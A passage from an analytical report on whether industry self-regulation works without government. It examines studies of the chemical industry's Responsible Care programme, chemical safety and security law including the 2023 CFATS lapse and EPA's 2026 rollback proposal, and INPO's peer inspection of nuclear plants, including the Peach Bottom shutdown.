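Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not corrected for self-selection in the model that showed members doing worse, and had relied on plants' own estimates of yearly changes in output, which were often unusable. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used employment data instead, and corrected for self-selection with instruments that included conditions at a firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began.

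In an early version of their study, which covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, most estimates showed no significant difference between members and comparable outsiders. The plausible range for the main estimate ran from a 2 per cent reduction in pollution per employee to a 12 per cent increase. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, estimated that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so the estimated difference equalled about four years of reductions.

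The published figure is large and depends on the instruments. A firm that joined the association decades ago may also have older plants. If so, past membership would be directly linked to pollution and would not be a valid instrument. The jump from a mostly insignificant result to 15.9 per cent is another reason to be careful with the exact number. The conclusion that the programme did not reduce emissions is firmer, because neither version of the study supports any reduction and King and Lenox found none with a different method.

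Moral hazard could explain why membership would make pollution worse. King and Lenox describe a common code as a "smoke screen" that makes firms look alike, making it harder for campaigners and regulators to identify the worst ones. In an early version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme's effect was worse at cleaner plants than at dirtier ones. They suspected that owners of cleaner plants were more inclined to enjoy the good publicity and reduce their efforts, while some dirtier plants benefited from pressure or advice.

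### Fewer accidents, by an uncertain number

The best evidence for the effect premise comes from accident data. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator.

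Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for the study *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give raw rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. But if riskier plants were more likely to join, membership could still have reduced accidents at member plants.

To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as their instrument the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act already required plants to control these pollutants with the best available technology, so a firm with a large share of them had to cut its pollution anyway. Following the pollution code cost such a firm little extra, and joining brought good publicity. They argued that the instrument would not affect accidents directly, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes does not stop a worker from falling or a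 vessel from overheating.

With this correction, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 per cent reduction. The table gives their estimates for member plants in the same units.

| Type of accident | With the programme | Same plants without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |
| Accidents linked to the codes or to process safety | 0.95 | 6.70 | −5.75 |
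| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 (not significant) |

When they used matching instead, the estimate was only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year.

The estimates of 2.99 and 0.66 differ because the two methods correct for different things. Matching, which gave 0.66, compares members with outsiders that resemble them in recorded ways, so it cannot allow for unrecorded dangers such as worn equipment or careless supervision. The instrument, which gave 2.99, is supposed to allow for these as well. In the model that used it, plants that joined were riskier than their recorded features suggested. The model therefore predicted that they would have been more dangerous without the programme, and estimated a larger improvement. The 0.66 estimate is too low if the instrument is valid, but 2.99 may be far too high if it is not.

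There are several reasons to distrust the larger number. Accidents linked to the codes or to process safety are a subset of all accidents, so members could not have had 6.70 of them and only 4.31 accidents in total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row with a separate model, and at least one model must be far off. The estimates for all accidents and for the code-related ones are also significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. Li and colleagues, who used the same instrument for later years, expected it to work in the opposite direction, because firms already paying for pollution controls would be less willing to join a voluntary programme as well. They found that it had no significant influence on membership between 1996 and 2010.

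Still, both methods suggest fewer accidents, and even the smaller estimated reduction is valuable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate the savings at $180 million a year.

The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest the programme may have helped mainly its early adopters, or that non-members later caught up.

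Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why accidents might have fallen when emissions did not. Accidents are expensive, and property damage alone came to about $26 million in studies they cite. Firms with safer plants also pay less for insurance and face fewer lawsuits. Managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by attending to safety, and workers have good reason to co-operate. Under Responsible Care, chief executives had to sign safety reports, and at regional meetings those from leading firms pressed executives whose firms were behind. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran call the programme an "attention correction device" because it reminded managers to do something that was already in their interest.

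Cutting toxic releases, by contrast, often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and a firm may gain nothing from it when the law does not regulate the chemical. The people downwind bear the harm whether or not the chief executive has signed a commitment to Responsible Care.

If this explanation is right, the programme had an effect where firms themselves bore much of the cost of failure. This gives only limited support to the substitution argument, since governments have most reason to regulate harms that fall on other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran treat self-regulation as a complement to regulation. Both groups of plants in their study were subject to the same federal safety rules, so the result cannot show what the programme would have achieved without those rules.

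The study also covers years in which no American plant had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, the accident that gave rise to the programme. A fall in small, fairly common accidents is weak evidence about large, rare ones. The process safety category is the most relevant, since it covers the leaks, fires and explosions that can grow into a disaster, but the estimate for that category is the one that exceeds the total.

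### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox had blamed the programme's weakness on the lack of penalties and suggested that informed outsiders might be able to impose them. The certification rule gave researchers a chance to test part of that idea. They measured how accidents and emissions changed at member plants after 2005 and subtracted the change at non-member plants over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If accidents fell by a tenth in both groups, the estimated effect of the audits on accidents would be zero.

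Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied this method to data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, even after allowing for self-selection.

Serious accidents are so rare, however, that the test could have missed a real improvement. Their 2014 working paper covered 1,460 facilities, which had only 150 accidents in sixteen years. The estimate was that certification increased accidents by 0.09 per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. Member plants had averaged 0.81, so auditors could have halved the number of accidents, had no effect, or made things somewhat worse. The researchers' explanation for the result was that safety measures are cheap and in a firm's interest, so members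 would have followed them without an auditor.

On that reasoning, auditors should make more of a difference where firms have less reason to comply. In the working paper, Li and colleagues argued that this was true of emissions, citing an early draft of another study in which members' emissions had fallen after certification began. But the finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions under several sets of assumptions.

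The most likely reason is that the auditors were checking inputs. An honest, independent auditor can confirm that a firm has the required system for reducing waste even if its waste stays the same. Some evidence points the other way. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on outside audits of management systems, and Li and colleagues cite two studies in which certified plants improved their environmental performance. But firms chose individually to get that certificate, while the chemical association required one of all its members, including those that did not want to improve.

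The reform did not make the association more open with researchers. Li and colleagues reported that, despite repeated calls and emails, it refused to tell them which firms had been members between 2002 and 2004. They had to assume that any firm listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

Members were stricter with their business partners than with one another. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized member firms in which some said Responsible Care had little effect on them beyond paperwork, and others called it a new way of thinking. But all 16 had begun to audit the companies that carried their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short. The distributors' association adopted its tougher code partly in response to such demands. Switching distributors is a simpler penalty than expelling a fellow member. Members' behaviour did change, but Nash had no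 data on whether this reduced spills or emissions.

### What the programme did for the industry's reputation

Responsible Care also aimed to improve the public's view of the industry, and it may have done better at this. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured reputation through share prices. If investors expect an accident at one company to bring boycotts, regulation or higher insurance costs to the whole industry, its competitors' shares should fall too.

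Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which people were injured or killed, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved from their expected values over five days, covering 735 firms in all. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, roughly what the firms responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole period. Once the programme began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

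The programme is a more plausible cause of the improvement than a general change of mood, such as fading memories of Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for a gradual fading and found no significant trend. Other things also changed around 1990, but the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member firms, even after allowing for conditions in each year. Their models explain only 1 or 2 per cent of the movement in share prices, which is normal in a study of this kind because so much else affects them.

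They think the programme worked by supplying information. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, and companies co-ordinated their response when something went wrong. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had not realised how many safety precautions it took and no longer had his earlier fears.

Some of this confidence may have been justified, if members were having fewer accidents. But the programme gave investors and neighbours little way to check, and the industry regained trust even though members cut emissions no faster than non-members. King and Lenox saw this danger in the programme's purpose. Overfishing reduces fishermen's own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly when the public notices, so a trade association can help its members by changing public opinion. A government would have been wrong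 to treat the industry's recovered reputation as evidence of cleaner plants.

The improved reputation also did little to reward the firms that had joined. Barnett and King found that members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members when another company had an accident. A firm could avoid the programme's costs by staying out and still benefit from the calmer market.

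## How chemical safety law grew beside Responsible Care

Between 1986 and 1990 Congress passed two major chemical safety laws, and by 1996 federal agencies had written accident rules that covered much of what Responsible Care asked of its members. Each new law makes it harder to show that the programme would have worked without government regulation, as the independence premise requires. The industry came closest to losing a government rule in July 2023, when Congress let the federal programme for chemical plant security expire.

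### The laws that followed Bhopal

The first law was the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It created the Toxic Release Inventory of factory emissions and provided for local committees to plan for chemical emergencies and tell residents which chemicals were nearby. It did not limit what a plant could release. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax the agency's accident rules, reports that a 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, which suggests that government rules can also become a formality.

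The second law, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, ordered two agencies to write rules to prevent chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published its process safety standard in 1992. EPA had a deadline of November 1993 for its own rule but did not finish it until June 1996.

EPA's rule covers any site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance. The site must work out its worst possible release, review its past accidents, run a prevention programme and agree emergency procedures with local responders. It must then send EPA a summary, called a risk management plan, and audit its own compliance every three years. The requirements are lightest for a process that has had no accident with effects beyond the site in five years and whose worst release would not reach places such as schools or hospitals. They are heaviest for processes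 that fall under OSHA's standard or belong to certain industries.

Like the codes of Responsible Care, these rules mostly prescribe procedures and set no target for the number of accidents. But federal inspectors can enforce them, and they apply to firms that never joined the association. EPA's rule covers farm suppliers, food factories and utilities, which had little reason to join an association of chemical manufacturers. The 1990 law also lets EPA take account of voluntary steps that owners have already taken.

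### How much of the programme went beyond the law

The association estimated that 87 per cent of the programme went beyond what regulation required in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. Debra Phillips, who ran Responsible Care for the association, gave these figures in the magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006. If the programme's content had stayed the same, the law would have gone from requiring 13 per cent of it to requiring 75 per cent in fourteen years.

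Phillips did not explain how the association arrived at these figures. If it counted requirements, a review of explosion hazards may have had the same weight as a meeting with neighbours, so the percentages would show little about how much safety each side contributed. The association was also using the figures to justify a costly reform to its members. Still, the direction of change is believable because the process safety and risk management rules both date from those years.

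Phillips said the law had "caught up" with Responsible Care, meaning that the association was a pioneer and Congress later imposed its practices on everyone. Alternatively, the members may have written down what they expected Congress to require. The association adopted the programme in October 1988, a little over a year before a Senate committee reported on the bill that became the 1990 amendments. The programme went furthest beyond the law just before Congress strengthened the law, so even its earliest results come from a period when the threat of legislation was strong.

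Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced accidents, but Li and colleagues could not find this effect in later years, and the growing overlap may explain why. From 1992, the process safety standard required many non-members to do roughly what members did under their process safety code. If the code had worked by making managers pay attention to hazards, the law would have spread the same habit to other firms and removed the difference between the two groups. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the code did some good before the law took effect, but a law was needed to bring the same practices to firms that had stayed out.

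State rules also led the industry to tighten Responsible Care. Once most of the codes repeated legal duties, membership no longer distinguished a firm from its competitors, and Phillips listed this first among the reasons for the 2002 reform. The other reasons included that performance had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders gave the programme little credit. Some members objected that outside certification would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and that nobody had shown management systems improved performance. Later studies that found no measurable benefit from certification suggest the second objection was sound.

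### Fewer planned inspections for members

As the law grew stricter, OSHA planned fewer inspections of firms in Responsible Care than of other firms. Li and Khanna (2018) report this in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, and find that the planned inspections of participants were possibly more lenient too. Planned inspections are the best guide to how closely the regulator chooses to watch a firm, because most other kinds follow an event at the plant, such as an accident or a complaint. Participants were no less likely than other firms to be inspected overall.

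Fewer inspections could be a sensible reward for membership. The industry's improved reputation also helped nonmembers, but only members got relief from inspections, which gave firms a private reason to join. If members really were safer, the agency could also send its inspectors where they would find more problems. But given members' mixed record on accidents and emissions, it is unclear that they deserved the relief. The arrangement resembles delegated inspection without the main safeguard of formal delegation, which is that the government can set conditions for the private checks it accepts.

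Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, give a reason to worry about this kind of reward. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when those that had promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace enforcement.

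The result about threats seems to conflict with the theory that firms regulate themselves to avoid a law. Both could be true if firms sign up because of threats but keep their commitments because of surveillance. A firm that joins only to escape punishment may do the minimum. If so, regulators who reward members with fewer planned inspections are reducing the surveillance that makes members keep their commitments.

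Short and Toffel studied promises to comply with laws already in force, not Responsible Care, so their findings cannot show how firms behave where there is no law to comply with. The findings do count against the independence premise, because even firms that had volunteered to police themselves did it better when regulators watched them closely.

### When the security programme lapsed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the association added security requirements to Responsible Care. The federal government had no comparable programme until 2007, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Sites that held any of more than 300 listed chemicals above certain quantities had to report them. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used these reports to identify high-risk sites, where an attack could do the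 most harm. By 2023, about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities were in this group. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, which covered matters such as fences, access to dangerous areas, cyber security and staff checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to correct its faults.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. In a notice, *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA announced that it could no longer inspect sites or require them to follow their security plans, but it encouraged sites to keep their security measures in place.

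The lapse of the security rule has one great advantage over studies of Responsible Care as a test of private rules. Firms chose whether to join the association, but the rule ended for all 3,200 sites on the same day, so self-selection cannot distort a comparison of the same sites before and after. Chemical sites covered by the separate maritime security law had never been subject to the rule, so they could serve as a control group.

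The lapse is still not a full test of what companies do when a state rule and all prospect of one disappear. CISA told sites that it would contact them if Congress restored the programme, so owners who expected its return had reason to keep their plans up to date. The accident rules of OSHA and EPA also stayed in force. Companies had already paid for much of their equipment, and a fence costs little to keep once it is built. Any decline in security would therefore probably be slow and start with yearly expenses such as guards, training and alarm monitoring.

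The fullest account of what followed is *Chemical Security* (September 2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The table shows who now sets the standard, checks compliance and punishes breaches at the former high-risk sites. It also covers finding the dangerous sites and checking staff for links to terrorism, two tasks that were particular to this programme.

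| Task | Until July 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Find the high-risk sites | CISA, from compulsory reports | Nobody, because CISA can no longer require reports |
| Set the standard | Federal rules with 18 standards | Each owner, plus Responsible Care for the association's members |
| Check compliance | Federal inspectors | The owner, plus outside auditors for the association's members |
| Punish breaches | CISA | No federal security agency |
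| Check staff against the terrorist watchlist | CISA, for about 500,000 people | Nobody, because companies have no access to the list |

GAO found that owners now decide what security their sites need and implement it themselves. It could not establish how much of the old federal regime they had kept. Even under that regime, inspectors had found unmonitored alarm systems and missing or incomplete background checks, so some sites would probably fall further short without a standard that inspectors could enforce.

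The association's members still had to meet a private security standard, but it did not cover many high-risk sites. Phillips put the members' share of American chemical production at about 90 per cent in 2006. Production is a poor measure of how many high-risk sites the standard covered, because CISA designated sites mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held, whoever owned them. The six companies that GAO interviewed, all with sites in the programme, included a gas and electricity utility, a pipeline operator, two fertiliser producers and two distributors.

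#### What companies could not do alone

All the groups GAO interviewed, which were CISA officials, the six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council, named the loss of the check against the terrorist watchlist as the greatest problem since the lapse. A company can confirm an applicant's identity or look up a criminal record, but only the government holds the watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security regards the search for terrorist ties as a job that only a government can do.

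The checks cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar for each person on the rolls when the programme ended. Over the programme's life, they identified 13 people on the watchlist. Being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack, so nobody can say how many attacks, if any, the checks prevented. The companies still wanted the checks back. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer them on a voluntary basis, but in August 2026 the department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems and arguing that its existing voluntary help was enough.

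That help was shrinking. CISA staff working directly on the chemical sector fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency stopped most of its free on-site assessments. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One described an illegal campfire that had spread to its plant's perimeter fence. Its contact at CISA had brought together police, firefighters, social services and the railway that owned the land next door, which the company would not have known how to do itself.

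Firms also valued being able to discuss weaknesses frankly with people they knew at CISA, without fear of a penalty. Firms are usually assumed to do the opposite, confiding in their trade association and hiding problems from the regulator. But GAO chose its companies partly because they were willing to talk, were near its auditors or had been recommended by CISA, so they may have been on unusually good terms with the agency.

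#### Why the lapse cannot settle the question

As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the end of the programme affected security. GAO tried to use the old records of inspections and violations, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO considered reliable. Researchers therefore have no baseline for studying the sudden lapse as a natural experiment, and they cannot tell what sites do now because reporting is no longer compulsory.

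The absence of an attack since 2023 does not show that companies are coping well either. A database of deliberate attacks that EPA cited in its accident rules lists no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. About three decades passed without such an attack before the federal programme existed, so we would expect a few more years without one after it ended, whether private security is good or bad. The attack-free years under the programme are equally weak evidence that it worked. Any later decline in security would also be hard to attribute, because CISA lost most of its staff for the sector two years after it lost its legal powers.

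The watchlist is clearer evidence on one narrow point, that private rules could not replace the state in a task that depended on the state's own information, however willing the companies were.

### The accident rule that the associations fought

The three trade associations in GAO's interviews were the American Chemistry Council, which runs Responsible Care, and the associations of chemical distributors and of fuel and petrochemical manufacturers. In May 2024 all three had joined a coalition that asked EPA to suspend and reconsider a new accident prevention rule, according to the history in EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. EPA refused in December 2024.

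The 2024 rule added several duties to the 1996 one:

- Many refineries and chemical plants had to study safer technologies and chemicals, and some had to install safeguards.
- A site that had an accident had to bring in an independent auditor to check its compliance.
- Workers gained a way to report hazards anonymously, and the rule restated that they could stop a process if a catastrophic release threatened.
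- People who lived or worked within six miles of a site could ask its owner for information about the chemicals there.

EPA adopted similar requirements in January 2017, removed most of them in 2019 and brought many back in 2024. After the change of administration, it announced another review in March 2025, and on 24 February 2026 it published a proposal to undo much of the 2024 rule.

The associations' different responses to the two federal programmes suggest that firms do not object to regulation as such. The watchlist checks cost them little, protected their sites from outsiders and gave them a service they could not buy. The accident rule would have required some of them to redesign plants and to tell neighbours about the hazards. EPA estimated that its proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, about 70 per cent of it from dropping the duty to install safer technology.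 Much of the benefit of that technology would go to people outside the plants. Responsible Care also seems to have done more about harms to the firms themselves than about harms to others.

When EPA released its proposal, the American Chemistry Council also defended it on the merits. Its *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026) praised a return to a "data-driven, performance-focused approach". The council described Responsible Care as its members' commitment to preventing accidents, and said decades of success had helped cut chemical incidents by 80 per cent. It gave no period or comparison for that figure, and did not separate the programme's effect from the law's. The council did not claim that Responsible Care made the rule unnecessary, but citing a private programme while welcoming a weaker state rule invites that conclusion, and the studies of Responsible Care do not support it.

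*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, counts more than 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at sites covered by EPA's rule. These figures show that serious accidents continued under both the law and the private programme, but not what the 2024 rule would have prevented or how many of the sites belonged to the programme's members.

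#### The proposal to drop independent audits

EPA proposed two options for the independent audits. One would remove the requirement. The other would apply it only to sites with two reportable accidents in five years, and EPA would collect the results and let the requirement expire after ten years. Under either option, EPA would still require such audits in settlements with firms that had broken the rules.

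EPA argued that it had changed its position too often and lacked the data to decide which sites needed an outside auditor. In 2022 it had cited trade associations' certification schemes as evidence that independent audits worked. In 2026 it questioned that evidence, because those schemes were voluntary and no quantitative evidence showed that outside auditors improved compliance with the law. The studies of Responsible Care's compulsory certification give limited support to EPA's doubts. But the association's auditors checked management systems against a private standard, whereas EPA's would have checked legal compliance at sites that had already had an accident. EPA still believed that some sites were auditing themselves badly.

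Cost was a minor consideration. Removing the audits entirely would save about $7.5 million a year, roughly 3 per cent of the proposal's total savings. EPA's stated reason for removing them was a lack of data, and the second option would produce that data while still saving about $1.9 million a year.

EPA proposed removing duties that lacked specific data showing they had reduced accidents or would do so. This test is hard for any safety rule aimed at rare events to pass, and almost impossible for one that has not yet taken full effect. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that several of the duties EPA wants to change were not due to begin until May 2027. By contrast, firms may rely on a private programme without anyone having to prove that it works.

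EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final decision late in the year and advised companies to obey the existing rules until then (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Earthjustice still described the rollback as a proposal in late September, and EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

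If EPA does repeal these duties, some firms may keep them. Mills and Brogdon (2026), who are lawyers for industry, advised companies in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* to consider retaining protections such as workers' authority to stop a dangerous process. They warned that dropping these protections could expose a company to negligence claims after an accident. A firm that took this advice would be following a voluntary rule because a court could otherwise make it pay damages.

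## Peer inspection with a regulator behind it: nuclear power in the United States

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has most of what Responsible Care lacked. Its inspectors come from outside the plant, it grades what they find, and a utility that resigned would put its insurance at risk. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Even a private regime this strong does not show that firms will police one another without the state, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been able to close a plant throughout INPO's history. In the best-documented case of a utility that resisted INPO's advice, the NRC had to use that power.

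### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. They funded INPO according to how many reactors each owned, and its 2010 budget was $99 million.

For each evaluation, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. About a third of the team are permanent INPO staff, and another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one visit. The team watches crews at work and in simulator exercises, and examines matters that cut across departments, such as whether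 the plant corrects its own faults and learns from faults elsewhere.

The team judges a plant against what INPO considers excellent practice and does not use a checklist. The NRC's rules, by contrast, set a minimum. The plant must answer the report with a list of planned actions. INPO watches the weaker plants more closely and arranges help for them from other stations. It posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant they came from, and visitors also take ideas home.

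The grades run from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference held most Novembers, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone at the conference.

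Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Reuters, in a report that Claims Journal carried, that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Unlike the Responsible Care self-assessments, the grades seem to make top managers answer for particular plants in front of people who understand the subject.

Good grades also lower a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the industry, covers plant damage, decontamination and lost power, and its staff can look at the grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would obtain equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had tried to leave by 2011. Unlike a member of the chemical association, a nuclear utility had a strong financial reason to stay.

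INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants, but the public does not see INPO's grades or reports. This secrecy lets inspectors be blunt and staff admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has at times criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

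### Shared fate

Utilities submit to this because they believe a serious accident at one plant would harm all of them. Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) for this reason. Industry officials told him that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, utilities began to see other companies' badly run plants as a threat to their own.

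A simple calculation shows why utilities would pay to inspect one another. Suppose one badly run plant has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost each of the other 25 utilities $2 billion in closures, new rules and cancelled projects. Each of them would then expect to lose $20 million a year, and together they would expect to lose $500 million, about five times INPO's budget for 2010.

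Shared fate gave the utilities a common interest, but they also needed a way to stop any one of them from letting the others pay. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a set of slides by a retired admiral and former INPO president, credits an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory, along with a strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power.

Ellis argued that nobody could replicate INPO mostly because other industries differ from nuclear power. American utilities served their own regions and competed little. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect, so they had little reason to worry about another utility's engineers walking through their control rooms. People in medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had considered similar schemes. Michael Bromwich, who then regulated offshore drilling, warned that oil companies might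 not want competitors' staff to see their proprietary techniques.

Much of the fear behind shared fate is of governments. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to close all its reactors, although no German plant had failed. In the United States, the federal Price-Anderson Act limits what operators would have to pay after an accident, so a utility has less to fear from the victims of an accident at another utility's plant than from a public backlash against nuclear power and the government's response. Without a government to fear, a utility would still worry about customers and investors, but other utilities' safety would matter less to it. Shared fate therefore supports the independence premise less than it first appears to.

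### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company operated the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, and the shutdown is often cited as evidence of INPO's strength. *Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's concerns prompted the order, but documents from the time show a different sequence of events.

The most useful source is a chronology that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC later that month (Austin, 1988). The table combines it with the NRC's own records.

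| Date | What INPO did | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found performance declining and told the company's two top executives | |
| December 1985 | Returned early and gave the plant the lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised the management and asked the chief executive to a meeting in Washington |
| October–November 1986 | Returned early again and raised the grade to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
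| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the shutdown |
| September 1987 | Lowered the grade to 5 again | Rejected the company's account of the causes |
| January 1988 | Asked the company to show INPO's findings to the NRC | |

INPO diagnosed the problem well. After the 1984 visit, its team described a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. A year later, Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the next meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about their defensiveness.

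The company drew up two improvement plans in response to INPO and the NRC, but neither changed how the operators behaved. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. Peach Bottom received a 5 after the December 1985 visit but still had a reactor running fifteen months later. The insurer does not seem to have forced a change either. In November 1984 the company instructed INPO to send the insurer every evaluation report, but Pate's chronology lists no action by the insurer in response to them.

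The plant closed because of a tip from engineers who worked there. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that achieved nothing they went to the NRC. Its regional office received the information on 24 March 1987 and the NRC ordered the shutdown a week later, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Operators and their supervisors had periodically slept on duty for at least five months, mainly on the night shift, so the sleeping had begun by about the time INPO raised the plant's grade. The NRC had also failed to discover the sleeping, although it had been criticising the plant's managers.

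None of the 31 entries in Pate's chronology shows INPO taking its concerns to the NRC before the shutdown. He wanted to show how many warnings the company had ignored, so he had good reason to include any such report. INPO may have passed on its worries informally, but the first recorded request to inform the NRC is in Pate's letter of January 1988, more than nine months after the shutdown order. Even then, he asked the company to give the NRC a copy. The engineers who had seen the problem firsthand went to the NRC rather than INPO.

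INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company asked it to form a panel of five advisers from the industry. In August 1987 a committee of the company's board asked INPO for a briefing. INPO said that the recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart but would not last, because the fundamental fault lay in the company's head office. In September the NRC's commissioners also refused to accept that the trouble was confined to the plant. In December INPO demanded to see the company's internal interviews and got access after strong resistance. In the interviews, one witness reported that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

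In his letter, Pate called the affair an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation" and complained that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, five days after forwarding the letter, and other senior executives also left. INPO wanted different management and had the standing in the industry to tell the board so, whereas a regulator might have settled for new operators and procedures.

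But the board asked for INPO's view only after the NRC had closed the plant. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine that was then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also fined 33 operators individually, which it had never done before, and did not vote to allow a restart until April 1989. A higher insurance premium and an awkward meeting with other chief executives were mild penalties by comparison.

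The private rule at Peach Bottom supplemented the state's and could not work alone. The NRC's own letters and private meetings had also failed, so its power to compel made the difference, not just the involvement of a public body.

Peach Bottom is a single case, and it reflects badly on INPO partly because it ended in public. If a chief executive had listened to INPO and fixed the plant, outsiders would not have heard about it. INPO's authority also grew after 1988, and by 2011 no site had received a rating of 5 since the late 1980s. But any executive who remembered Peach Bottom would have remembered the NRC's order as well as Pate's letter, so the later record cannot show how INPO would have fared without the NRC.

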